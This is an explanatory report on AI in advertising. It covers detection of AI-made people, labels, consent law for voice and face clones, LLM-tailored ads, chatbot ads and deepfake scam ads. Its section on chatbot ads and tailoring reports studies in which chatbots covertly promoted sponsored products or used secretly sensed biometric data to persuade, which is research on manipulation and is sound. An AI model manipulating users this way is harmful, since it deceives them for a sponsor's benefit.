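Most viewers can't recognise AI-made people without a label. James Dunn published a study of AI-generated faces in the *British Journal of Psychology* in February 2026. MediaCat reports that people in the study with average face-recognition ability did "only slightly better than chance". They were still confident, which may be more worrying, because viewers who trust their own judgement have little reason to look for a label.

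People thought that about 59% of AI-generated advertising pictures might be human-made, according to the Technical University of Munich (TUM). In MediaScience's video study, 36% of the people who saw the advertisement without a label realised that AI was involved. The share who could actually recognise AI in that advertisement may be lower, because some of the 36% may have been suspicious of everything. To find out, researchers also have to show people human-made advertisements and count how often they wrongly suspect AI.

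People don't seem to mind a synthetic voice as long as it sounds natural. The young adults in the Linnaeus interviews trusted voices with a human pace and cadence more than fast or robotic ones. This finding would favour the dermatologist's cloned voice, which copies a real person's way of speaking.

People judge whether a picture is AI-made partly by its style. According to TUM's summary, vivid colours make people suspect AI and prominent faces make them think of a human creator, though AI is good at producing attractive pictures with prominent faces. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people who saw art without labels also tended to credit the works they liked to humans, whoever had made them. The researchers had removed obvious flaws from the AI pictures, so the usual advice to look for odd hands or garbled text was of little use. They couldn't establish whether people liked a work because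 they thought a human had made it, or thought a human had made it because they liked it.

The same pattern appears in real advertising. In the 16-billion-impression data, which cover more than 7,000 advertisers and almost 50 product categories, AI-generated pictures drew more clicks than human-made ones only if they didn't look AI-generated. This quasi-experiment compared advertisements that companies had chosen to run, so differences between the companies may explain some of the gap, but it covers far more products than the NYU campaign did. The finding also means that the AI advertisements that work best are the ones viewers are least able to identify, so labels are most informative on those advertisements.

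Kerim and colleagues tracked people's eyes and found that AI labels attract attention early and draw it away from the persuasive parts of an advertisement. In MediaScience's test, however, half the viewers didn't realise that AI was involved even with text on the screen throughout, and a small icon raised awareness by only two points over no label, which is within the range of chance. These findings are compatible. Each participant in the eye-tracking experiments saw advertisements under several conditions, which probably taught them to look for the label, and people can look at words for a moment without remembering them after the video ends.

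### What people say they want

Le and colleagues cite a YouGov survey in which about 67% said brands should disclose AI-generated product images. In MediaScience's study, 60% wanted a disclosure when AI simulates a human, 45% when it produces a voice, and 21% when it only adjusts colour and lighting. This order roughly matches the law, since New York and California regulate synthetic performers and nobody regulates colour correction. People preferred an icon to text by 13 points, though the icon was the least informative label.

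People judge the practice itself more harshly. In a May 2026 Gallup survey of 3,270 American adults, reported by Mobilocard, 62% called it unacceptable for businesses to generate people or voices with AI, as did 73% of those under 30. A month earlier, the advertising technology company FreeWheel surveyed 2,496 viewers, and only about 10% said they found AI-made advertisements off-putting. Mobilocard's explanation is that Gallup asked people to judge a practice, while FreeWheel asked them to judge an advertisement. FreeWheel, which belongs to Comcast, sells AI tools for trading video advertising, so it has a stake in the milder result.

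People also don't predict their own reactions well. Most of the younger consumers in the IAB's research expected a label wouldn't put them off, but people who saw one in the NYU campaign clicked much less. It is reasonable to want a label and then click less when it appears, because some people want labels so that they can avoid AI-generated advertisements.

Advertisers often treat lost clicks as harm done by the label. That is fair where the label leads people to reject a product they would have been happy with, which may be what happened to the handmade goods in Patil and Rice's studies. It is less fair where people clicked on the unlabelled picture because of a false belief. The two cases are hard to distinguish using click counts. An experiment that tracked buyers' purchases, refunds and repeat orders for a few months, with and without a label, would distinguish them much better.

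## Consent to use a person's face or voice

The dermatologist objects to the cloned voice itself, regardless of whether a label reduces the face-cream company's clicks. How easily the doctor can stop the advertisement depends on where it runs.

### The American right of publicity

In 1902 New York's highest court ruled against Abigail Roberson, whose portrait a flour company had printed on some 25,000 posters without asking her. The legislature changed the law a year later. Under sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law, nobody may use a living person's name, picture or voice in advertising without their written consent. The law applies even if the person isn't famous and the advertisement deceives no one. Most other states recognise a similar right, usually called the right of publicity, by statute or in case law.

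Consent must come from the person depicted. If a conference organiser filmed the dermatologist's lecture and sold the agency a licence to the film, the agency may copy the film but still has no permission to use the dermatologist's voice.

California's statute is less certain to cover clones. Ford's advertising agency asked Bette Midler to sing in a commercial, and when she refused, it hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. A federal appeals court held in 1988 that the statute didn't apply because the word "voice" in it meant Midler's actual voice. She still won, because the court found that California's case law protects the distinctive voice of a widely known singer, and a jury awarded her $400,000. A clone falls between a recording and an imitation, since software derives it from the person's real voice but the person never spoke the words. Midler would win under the case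 law even if the statute didn't cover clones, but a dermatologist known mainly to patients would probably have to persuade a court that a clone is an "actual" voice.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, explicitly protects any voice that people can readily identify as a particular person's, whether real or simulated. It also covers companies that supply tools whose main purpose is to make unauthorised replicas.

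Using a dead person's face or voice requires consent from the heirs or whoever else holds the rights. California protects a dead person's likeness for 70 years and New York for 40, but both protect it only if it had commercial value. New York's 2021 law let makers of scripted films avoid liability for a dead performer's replica by adding a conspicuous disclaimer, but it did not give advertisers that option. Governor Hochul tightened the law in December 2025, on the same day she signed the state's labelling law for synthetic performers.

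Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, have used a New York statute from 1903 to challenge the alleged cloning of their voices. They sold short recordings through the freelance website Fiverr, for $1,200 and $400 respectively. According to their complaint, the anonymous buyers worked for Lovo, an AI voice company, and had told Lehrman that the recordings were for academic research and Sage that they were for internal test scripts. The actors say Lovo then sold clones of their voices under invented names and used them to promote its service. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed their trademark claims and most of their copyright claims, because copyright protects a recording but not the voice itself. The judge let their claims under sections 50 and 51 of the 1903 statute go ahead, along with claims for breach of contract and deceptive practices, but did not decide whether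 the allegations were true.

### Personality rights in Europe

Germany protects people's faces and voices through a general right of personality, which courts have developed from the constitution. Manfred Lehmann, the German voice of Bruce Willis, relied on it to sue a YouTuber who had used an AI voice that sounded like his in two videos, which also promoted the YouTuber's online shop. The YouTuber argued that he had lawfully obtained the voice from a software provider and that the videos were satire. In August 2025 a Berlin court rejected both arguments and awarded Lehmann €2,000 per video, the fee he could have charged for a licence. German courts award such a fee even to people who would never have agreed to the use. However, an advertiser that gets caught may pay only about what it would have paid for permission, plus legal costs.

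Sweden's Act on Names and Images in Advertising requires consent, but Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes* points out that it covers only names and images. A dermatologist could invoke the Act against a video that showed their face, but not against one that contained only their voice.

Britain has no general right in one's own image. A celebrity can sue for "passing off", which means misleading the public into believing that the celebrity endorsed something. In 1999, the radio station Talk Radio did this to the racing driver Eddie Irvine by altering a photograph of him holding a mobile phone so that he appeared to hold a radio with the station's name on it. The Court of Appeal awarded him £25,000, the minimum he said he would have accepted for an endorsement. Because the claim depends on a false impression, a label that corrected the impression might defeat it. An ordinary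 doctor would find it hard to bring such a claim, since it requires a reputation that an endorsement could exploit.

France's criminal code punishes anyone who publishes AI-made images or speech of a person without their consent, unless the content is obviously artificial or expressly labelled as such. A label can therefore protect the face-cream company from prosecution, but the doctor could still sue under the civil law on privacy and image.

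### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may help the dermatologist more than any of these rights because its protection does not depend on fame or market value. A recording of an identifiable person's voice is personal data, and so is a clone if listeners can tell whose voice it is, even though the doctor never said the words. The agency needs a legal basis for collecting the recordings, training the voice model and publishing the result. Without consent or a contract, it would have to argue that its own interests outweigh the doctor's. That would be very difficult, since people who give lectures do not expect their voices to be used in advertisements for wrinkle cream.

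The doctor can demand that the company and the agency delete the recordings and the clone, claim compensation for any harm, including distress, and complain to the data protection authority. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. Labelling the content as AI-generated doesn't supply the missing legal basis. The GDPR covers only living people, so if the doctor had died, the family would have to rely on national law.

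Consent under the GDPR must be specific, informed and freely given, and the person can withdraw it at any time. Advertisers dislike the right to withdraw because a performer could stop a campaign a week after it starts. They can often rely on a contract instead, which the GDPR treats as a separate legal basis for using personal data. A contract justifies only the processing needed to carry it out, so an agreement to narrate a patient information film wouldn't justify building a voice model for other uses.

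### The NO FAKES bill

Congress has been considering a national right for about three years but has not enacted one. The version of the bill introduced on 20 May 2026 is the fourth, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it on 18 June, as Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports. Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of its sponsors, brought it to the Senate floor on 30 September, where her fellow Republican Ted Cruz alone blocked it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

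Senator Chris Coons's substitute text of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would let everyone authorise or refuse the use of a highly realistic, computer-generated copy of their voice or likeness. People could license this right during their lifetime but not sell it outright. A company that publishes a replica would owe at least $25,000 per work if it knew, or wilfully avoided knowing, that the replica was unauthorised. Disclosing that AI made the replica would not be a defence.

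Under the bill, a business that isn't an online service would avoid liability if it removed the replica as soon as feasible after learning of the violation. That would help a cosmetics company whose agency had assured it that the doctor agreed, but not the agency, which knew the doctor hadn't.

In *Tell Congress*, written for the digital rights group EFF, Trendacosta (2026) objects that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship. The concern is reasonable for parodies and political videos, because a platform that receives a complaint has good reason to remove the material before assessing the complaint. It is much weaker for a commercial that uses a doctor's voice to sell a cream. The bill exempts commentary, satire and news, but an advertisement would be exempt only if it promoted such a work.

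The revised NO FAKES Act would pre-empt future state laws on digital replicas, according to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office. States that have no such laws yet would therefore lose the chance to go further than Congress.

### Denmark's proposal

Denmark already bans using a person's picture commercially without permission, according to Mondaq's *The Danish Copyright Act*. The government introduced a bill for a broader rule in parliament on 8 October 2026, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). The bill would allow satire, parody and political or social criticism, unless they amount to misinformation that seriously endangers others. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hopes it will take effect at the turn of the year, according to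 B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). News outlets had reported no final vote by early December.

The government's *Proposal for Act amending the Copyright Act* (2025) would forbid anyone to publish a realistic digital imitation of a person's physical characteristics, including the voice, without that person's consent. The protection would cover everyone, not only performers, and would last until 50 years after death. The draft made no exception for labelled imitations.

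Critics mostly accept the aim but dispute the choice of copyright law. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), notes that people in deepfakes seldom own the copyright in the source material, and that the Danish authorities say they don't intend to create a new copyright. Bernt Hugenholtz, a Dutch copyright scholar, argues against the approach in Wolters Kluwer's *Deepfake bills in Denmark and the Netherlands*. A Dutch member of parliament has proposed similar legislation, and Visser (2026) compares the two proposals in *The Dutch and Danish proposals for legislation on deepfakes*.

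Copyright law exists largely to let people trade permissions, so one worry is that people could sign away a right designed to keep their faces out of advertisements when they sign an employment contract. The Danish government can fairly answer that people already sell permission to use their faces. For the dermatologist, it matters more that the rule would cover voices and wouldn't require proof of reputation.

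| Rules | Whose consent | For how long | What an advertiser risks | Does a label help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, sections 50 and 51 | The person's, in writing | Life | A court order and damages, with punitive damages for knowing use | No |
| California, living people | The person's | Life | At least $750, or actual losses, plus profits | No |
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | The person's, then the heirs' | Life and 10 years, longer if commercial use continues | A court order, losses and profits | No |
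| Germany, personality right | The person's, then the family's | Life and about 10 years | A court order and a licence fee | Hardly, for advertising |
| GDPR | The person's, unless another legal basis applies | Life | Deletion, compensation and fines | No |
| NO FAKES bill (not law) | The person's, then the right holder's | Life and 10 years, renewable up to 70 | At least $25,000 per work for a company | No |
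| Danish draft of 2025 (not law) | The person's | Life and 50 years | Removal and compensation | No |

### What valid consent contains

People can consent and still be surprised by how their likeness is used. Simon Lee, a South Korean actor, licensed his likeness to an AI marketing company. The news agency AFP reported in 2025 that he later found his avatar posing as a doctor and recommending dubious health cures, and that his contract prevented him from having the videos removed. Recent laws focus on the scope of consent, which was the problem in his case.

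New York's Fashion Workers Act, in force since June 2025, requires a model management company or its client to get clear written consent before creating or using a model's digital replica. The consent must state the scope, purpose, rate of pay and duration of the use, and the management company can't include it in its contract to represent the model. Ordinary retouching and colour correction don't count as making a replica. Fines can reach $3,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones, and models can also sue.

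California has a wider rule for anyone who performs work. A contract clause that lets a company use a replica of a person in place of work they would have done is unenforceable if it doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and neither a lawyer nor a union represented the person. A vague clause can therefore still be enforceable if a lawyer or union represented the person. New York adopted a similar rule, and both have been in force since January 2025.

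The actors' union SAG-AFTRA negotiated terms for digital replicas in its 2025 contract for commercials. Producers must get a performer's informed consent, based on a reasonably specific description of the use, and must pay for that use. Performers in commercials have traditionally earned a fee for the day of filming and further fees as the commercial runs. A replica can appear in a new commercial without a day of filming, so a performer paid only for days worked would earn nothing from it.

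For the dermatologist, a sound agreement would cover at least these points:

- Uses: one thirty-second video for this cream, in named countries and on named platforms, with no use of the recordings to train other models.
- Duration: six months, after which the company takes the video down and deletes the voice model.
- Pay: a fee for the video, and another fee for each new version or extension.
- Approval: the doctor signs off the script and the finished video, and any later change to the wording.
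- Withdrawal: the doctor can stop the video if the evidence for the cream turns out to be weak, with a stated notice period and a rule on refunding the fee.

Neither New York's two laws nor California's require script approval, so a doctor who wants it has to negotiate for it. That approval may be the most valuable term for someone whose livelihood depends on professional judgment. The take-down clause also matters, because the NO FAKES text would limit a living person's licence to ten years but let a replica made under it stay in use afterwards, in keeping with the licence's terms. Without that clause, the doctor's voice could still be used to sell cream long after the licence expired.

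### The dermatologist's options

If the dermatologist never agreed to the advertisement, in New York the doctor can seek damages and a court order to stop the video, even if the cosmetics company honestly believed its agency had permission. That belief would protect the company only from punitive damages. In California, the doctor must show that the company knowingly used the voice, and must also get past the question that *Midler* left open. If the video names the doctor, the case is easier, because most of these laws also protect names.

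In the EU, the doctor's best first step is probably a GDPR request for the source of the recordings and their deletion. The request is free and forces the company to find out what its agency did. A claim under national personality law could follow, though the licence fee for a little-known doctor might be small.

Suppose the agency does have a signed form from an educational podcast the doctor recorded in 2023, allowing use of the recordings "in any media". The form permits replaying the podcast but doesn't describe new speech about a product, so it wouldn't be specific enough for the GDPR, and a New York or California court could well refuse to read it as consent to a replica. Even an agreement that clearly covered the replica would settle only the doctor's own complaint, because the rules on expert endorsements and labels would still apply.

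### A presenter with nobody to ask

When an AI-generated person in a marketing video is not copied from anyone real, there is no one to refuse consent. This is much of the commercial appeal, since advertisers need no contract with a performer and no performer can withdraw. But the generated person may turn out to resemble a real one.

American courts have long acted against advertisements that deliberately resemble a celebrity. In 1984 a New York judge stopped a Christian Dior advertisement that used a look-alike of Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis, although the look-alike was entitled to sell the use of her own face. A federal appeals court went further in *White v. Samsung* (1992), letting the game-show host Vanna White sue under California law over a robot in a blonde wig beside a game board like hers. An agency that types a celebrity's name into its prompt, or uploads her photograph as a reference,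 is in a similar legal position, and its saved prompts would be evidence against it.

Accidental resemblance is harder to deal with, because some real women will look like the AI-generated presenter in a skincare video. California's requirement of knowing use protects the agency until someone complains. The NO FAKES text excuses a purely coincidental resemblance if the real person is not publicly recognised or their likeness has no commercial value. That excuse doesn't cover a celebrity with a marketable face, and a disclaimer about resemblance wouldn't count as evidence of coincidence. The agency should run an image search on the presenter's face before publishing and keep its prompts. If a real woman comes forward with a convincing likeness, the agency should replace the presenter, which takes an afternoon.

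Actors and models object that consent rules protect only the people whom advertisers copy, not those they stop hiring. When a production company promoted an AI-generated "actress" called Tilly Norwood in 2025, SAG-AFTRA replied that the character came from a program trained on the work of countless performers without permission or payment. On this view, such a character copies so many people that none of them has a claim.

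The performers' objection has some merit, because the model couldn't have produced the synthetic performer without pictures of real faces. But publicity rights protect a person's identity, and nobody is recognisable in her. A photographer who has learned from ten thousand portraits owes the sitters nothing. Performers can answer that the photographer doesn't then put the sitters out of work at almost no cost, but that is a complaint about competition. A right to refuse consent is poorly suited to addressing it, and a levy on synthetic performers or collective bargaining would fit better.

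The union's commercials contract requires producers to notify the union and negotiate if they plan to use a synthetic performer in place of a human one. The contract binds only producers who have signed it, and a small agency making a social media video probably hasn't.

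## Personal data in AI-tailored advertising

The dermatologist can object to the use of a voice, and the viewer may object that the platform used her browsing history to pick her for the face-cream video. Every viewer has seen the same video so far, but the agency could now use a language model to write a different message for each person.

### From a browsing history to a sentence

A platform or advertiser first collects data, such as the pages people read, what they buy and when they are online. Software then infers traits from the data. If a woman has read two articles about wrinkles, looked at mother-of-the-bride dresses and often browses at two in the morning, the software might infer that her daughter is getting married, that she sleeps badly and that she worries about how she will look. A language model receives these guesses, along with the facts a company can prove about its anti-wrinkle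 cream, and writes an ad such as "In June you'll be in every photograph." The system then records whether she clicked or bought, and uses the result to choose or write the next version.

In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) describe a system that uses a knowledge graph, a database of how things are connected, to link a person's traits to a product's features. A language model then turns those links into advertising copy.

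*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) describes a feedback step in which a generative model wrote many marketing messages, a second model predicted which would do best, and the generative model used that ranking to write improved ones. In a live test of 50 messages, the top six were all improved AI versions. The best drew 45.1% more engagement than the best human-written message, though choosing the winner from many noisy results tends to exaggerate its lead. The message the prediction model ranked first finished 43rd, so such a system still needs the reactions of real viewers. The test looked for the best message overall and did not tailor messages to individuals.

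Advertisers have inferred people's interests for many years, but older systems used the guesses to choose among finished advertisements. A guess about a woman's wedding, for example, could determine which of five videos she saw, but not change the script. Someone at the agency had approved all five, and thousands of other people saw each one, so a competitor or regulator could find it. When a model writes the message, the guess affects the wording. Perhaps only one person ever sees the message, and unless the company keeps a copy, nobody can check it afterwards.

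### Does tailoring persuade people?

Controlled experiments modestly support the idea that personal data makes AI-written messages more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, in which language models tried to change people's minds about political issues. Some models knew the person's starting opinion and reasons for it, and some were also trained on data such as age, gender and party. Personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method of personalising added more than one point.

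Simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points, and personal data added only about a twentieth of that. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, which is a greater danger to an advertiser that must prove its claims.

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, measured actual donations, though the sums were small. Participants read six posts from cancer charities and could donate some or all of a ten-cent bonus. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a different kind of person. In the first experiment, with 658 people, posts tailored to the reader raised no more than generic ones. In the second, with 642 people, they raised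 an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts. Some of this gain may be due to the human writers, because the AI-written posts were the same in both experiments but the second used new human writers, who wrote for people like themselves.

Ratings of the AI-written posts show a similar pattern. In the second experiment, readers rated tailored and generic posts almost equally persuasive, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of seven, but rated posts written for the wrong kind of person lower, at 4.55. If the woman was looking at dresses for a friend, the line about June could be less persuasive than a generic message.

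Meguellati and colleagues showed 400 people advertisements that AI and experts had written for particular personality traits. People chose the AI-written ones 51.1% of the time and the experts' 48.9%, which is not a significant difference. This suggests that a company can get expert-level tailoring at almost no cost, but the study can't show that tailoring works because it didn't compare tailored advertisements with untailored ones. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly tested personalisation.

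The models in the political experiments gained little from personal data, even though they had read people's own reasons for their views, which is more than most advertisers know. Advertisers could reply that age and politics are crude facts compared with a daughter's wedding, and that people hold political opinions more firmly than opinions about face cream. Newer models may also make better use of such data, and even a small gain can be profitable. If a million people see an advertisement and 2% buy, 5% more buyers means 1,000 extra sales, and the extra versions cost almost nothing to write.

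### The rules at each step

In the EU, the GDPR requires a legal basis for processing personal data, which in practice means consent when a company tracks people across websites. The ePrivacy Directive separately requires consent before a site places a tracking cookie. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a social network's commercial interest in personalised advertising doesn't outweigh the interests of users who haven't consented. People can also object to direct marketing, including the profiling behind it, and the company must then stop.

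A guess about an identifiable person is personal data too. If it concerns health, religion, politics or sexual orientation, a company generally needs explicit consent to use it for advertising. The Court held in 2022 that this protection also covers data that reveal such facts indirectly. For example, a woman's reading about hot flushes and broken sleep might suggest menopause, whereas reading about wrinkles probably reveals nothing about her health.

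The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, adds further limits for online platforms. They may not show advertisements based on profiling with these sensitive kinds of data, even if the user consented. They also may not use profiling to advertise to someone they know with reasonable certainty is a minor. For every advertisement, they must tell users who paid for it and the main reasons it was shown to them.

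Since August, the AI Act has required anyone who uses an emotion recognition system to tell the people exposed to it. The Act defines these systems as those that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a heartbeat. The requirement therefore covers an advertisement that reacts to a frown on camera, but not software that infers sadness from what someone types or reads. The Act also bans manipulative AI techniques that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, but persuading someone to buy a face cream they don't need is unlikely to meet that threshold.

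The United States has no general federal privacy law, but about twenty states have their own. Most let companies use ordinary data until a person opts out of targeted advertising or the sale of their data. These laws usually define targeted advertising as ads based on tracking across different companies' websites and apps, so the opt-out does not cover ads based on what a company learned on its own service or on what someone is currently viewing. California treats inferences about a person as personal information, and its attorney general said in 2022 that people can ask to see the inferences a company holds about them.

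| What the system uses | EU | Most US state privacy laws |
|---|---|---|
| Pages she read on other companies' websites | Consent | Allowed until she opts out |
| Purchases from the cosmetics company's own shop | Consent or a legitimate interest; she can object | Usually outside the opt-out |
| A guess that she is in menopause | Explicit consent; a platform can't use it for profiled advertising even then | Consent in many states, though some cover only a diagnosis |
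| Any profile, if she is 15 | A platform that knows her age can't use it for advertising | Consent or a ban in a growing number of states |

The feedback step also needs a legal basis, because recording that this woman made a purchase after reading about photographs creates new data about her that she may never learn exists.

### The "Active Listening" case

In the United States, the FTC can also act when a company lies about its data. Cox Media Group (CMG) and two smaller firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, sold a service called "Active Listening" to small businesses. They said that it used AI to pick up conversations from people's smart devices in real time and target advertisements at people in a chosen area. In May 2026 the FTC alleged that three of their claims were false:

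- The service listened to conversations. In fact it used no voice data at all.
- It placed advertisements in the areas that customers wanted. It did not do so accurately.
- Consumers had opted in. The companies had never asked them, and counted people's acceptance of apps' mandatory terms of service as consent.

According to the complaints, customers actually got email lists that the companies had bought from data brokers and resold at a significant markup. The companies settled, so no court tested the allegations. The FTC (2026) announced on 27 August that the orders were final and that the three firms would pay $930,000 in total, with $880,000 coming from CMG and $25,000 from each of the others. The orders last 20 years, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight*, and prohibit the firms from misrepresenting their use of voice data, consumers' consent or how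 precisely they can target a location.

The money goes to CMG's customers, the businesses that paid for a service that didn't exist. The people on the email lists get nothing, because the charges concerned what the firms told their customers. The FTC added that if the service had worked as advertised, collecting voice data without adequate consent would itself have violated Section 5. That remark is not a ruling, but advertisers can take it as a warning that clicking through an app's terms doesn't amount to consent to being recorded at home.

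### Advertising inside chatbots

People now tell chatbots much of what a microphone might have picked up. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 31 August their annualized revenue was $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, published in October, reports 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers.

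Google sells advertisements in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that Google is extending them to ten more countries and, in the United States, to answers to follow-up questions. Google promises to label the advertisements clearly. *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that the company's updated privacy policy lets insights from a user's connected Gmail, Photos and Drive influence these advertisements. For example, a wedding invitation in Gmail would be much stronger evidence that a user is going to a wedding than a search for dresses.

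According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, only users of its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go, see advertisements, which are labelled and appear below the chatbot's answer. The system uses the current conversation, general location and language. If personalisation is on, it can also use past chats, the chatbot's saved memories of the user and earlier reactions to advertisements. OpenAI says that advertisements don't influence answers and that advertisers never see the chats. It doesn't place advertisements near conversations about health or politics, or show them to accounts it believes belong to under-18s. These exclusions require OpenAI to infer more about users, because it has to classify what they are talking about and estimate their age from how they use the service.

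Advertisers can still learn something from a click. They can suggest contexts for an advertisement, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) describes tools that track what people do after clicking. If the cosmetics company runs a separate advertisement for people discussing weddings, it can guess why a visitor has come.

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) relies on consent for personalised advertisements and on the company's legitimate interests for what it calls generic ones, so users can object to generic advertisements but aren't asked first. These can still draw on the current chat. A woman who asks for help with a wedding speech and mentions that she hates photographs of herself has told the system more than months of browsing would. OpenAI can argue that it uses such remarks only briefly and doesn't disclose them to the advertiser, but the Court of Justice might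 still find that people don't expect them to lead to advertisements.

The Digital Services Act's limits may not protect a chatbot user, because they apply to online platforms, which store users' content and make it available to the public. A chatbot that answers one person at a time doesn't clearly fit that description. Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026) reported in August that it was unclear how regulators would approach ads in chatbots.

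How much a label protects people depends on whether the chatbot itself promotes the product. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. With an ordinary search engine that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% chose one. With a chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to promote the sponsored books, the share rose to 61.2%. Adding a "Sponsored" label and a warning reduced it only to 55.5%, and the change was not significant.

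ChatGPT's current advertisements resemble the neutral list, so the promise to keep them out of the answers protects users more than the label does. The promise doesn't cover conversations that users start with an advertiser through an advertisement, where the replies are meant to sell, whether a person or a machine writes them.

A more direct warning may work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested two notices, one saying that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion" and one with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge, and found that disclosing the intent to persuade made the chatbot less persuasive. The experiment followed the procedures of Hackenburg and colleagues' opinion studies, so the notice might work less well on shoppers, who already expect sellers to try to persuade them. The AI Act requires disclosure that a chatbot is AI, but not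 that it has been instructed to persuade.

### Inferences that the viewer never sees

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain why a person is seeing an advertisement, but not why it is worded as it is. For example, a woman might see a skin care advertisement worded around a guess that she has a wedding coming up, while the platform's explanation lists only "interested in skin care". She could request her data under the GDPR, which should cover a stored inference. But the guess may exist only briefly in a model's prompt, and a company that has deleted the prompt would have no record of it to give her.

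Some systems may not explicitly infer sensitive traits. Software that keeps testing wording and recording sales can learn that people who browse at two in the morning buy more after reading about looking tired. The effect on them is the same as if the software had labelled them insomniac or unhappy, but there is no sensitive inference to ask consent for.

In a small experiment reported in *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people in virtual-reality headsets argued with a chatbot about everyday opinions. In some conversations, the chatbot secretly received their heart rate and pupil size. Before they knew about this, people rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the data. It also asked fewer questions. The chatbot was told to infer the person's state and adapt whenever it had the data, so this instruction may account for some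 of the effect. After the researchers disclosed the sensing, the gap shrank to 0.33 points, but these conversations always came last, so fatigue or practice may have contributed.

In the EU, a company that did this in an advertisement would have to disclose under the AI Act that the system was reading emotions, but not which sentence it had changed as a result. Wei and colleagues recommend letting people inspect how their signals shaped the conversation and offering a mode that doesn't use them. The face-cream company could do something similar by keeping each prompt with the message it produced, showing both to any viewer who asks, and offering everyone the version that doesn't rely on guesses about them. On current evidence, the company would lose few sales by doing this.

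## Deepfake scam advertisements and the duties of platforms

The face-cream company can explain its advertising to viewers because it has a name, an address and a reason to stay in business. Scammers who use the same tools have none of these, so most of the rules described so far can't be enforced against them. The platform is often the only party that both sees a scam advertisement and can stop it.

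On 19 August 2026, Ghent's university hospital, UZ Gent, warned the Belgian public about AI-generated videos in which medical professionals appear to recommend supplements and medicines (Newsmonkey, *UZ Gent waarschuwt voor AI-deepfakes*, 2026). One of the victims, Professor Piet Hoebeke, never agreed to appear and has gone to the police. The hospital said that none of its staff had made or approved the videos, and asked people not to respond to them or share them.

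This was the third large Belgian case in six months. Scammers had already misused the identities of Marc Van Ranst and Geert Meyfroidt of UZ Leuven, and showed Meyfroidt praising a homeopathic slimming product. A year earlier, UZ Leuven's *Fake advertising on social media* (2025) had warned of Facebook and Instagram advertisements that carried the hospital's name and logo. That statement doesn't mention AI, which scammers don't need for copying a logo but can use to make a doctor appear to speak.

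Some of these fakes can endanger health as well as waste money. *Deepfake technology exploited a well known endocrinologist’s trust and authority* (Whitehead, 2025) describes a Facebook advertisement that led Australians with type 2 diabetes to a faked interview in which Professor Jonathan Shaw appeared to disparage metformin, the usual first drug for the disease. The interview could lead patients to stop taking the drug.

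### How the advertisement reaches people

Scammers first need an advertising account, which they can open through a platform's self-service page or get through a reseller. In Taipei Times (2025), a reporter who obtained several accounts from resellers explains that Meta gives its official agency partners special protections, including human review before it removes a flagged advertisement. If an advertiser has no agency, Meta's systems often shut down its flagged advertisements immediately. A suspicious advertiser using a reseller could therefore have more time before removal than an honest business without an agency.

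The scammer then uploads the video and picks an audience likely to trust the person in it. Viewers who click arrive at a copy of a news site or shop, where they pay a small fee or enter their card details, as Rijo describes. Some scammers also use cloaking, showing the platform's reviewers a harmless page and everyone else the scam page. In investment scams, the link may lead to a private chat group, where scammers continue persuading victims out of the platform's view.

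When a platform removes a deepfake scam advertisement, another takes its place. NDTV reported in 2024 that Hilary Jones, a British television doctor, had hired an investigator to track fakes of himself and told journalists that removed videos reappeared the next day under another name. The size of the trade helps explain why removing one advertisement achieves so little. AI Forensics' *Meta's Failing Ad Moderation* (2025) identified more than 46,000 advertisements for unapproved drugs or with deceptive health claims, which Meta had approved and shown to Europeans more than 292 million times since 2023, an average of only about 6,300 showings each.

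| Step | Who could stop it | Why it often gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The platform, by checking who the advertiser is | Few countries require a check, and resellers supply accounts |
| Video | The platform, by matching faces and examining the claims | The software knows only the faces on its list |
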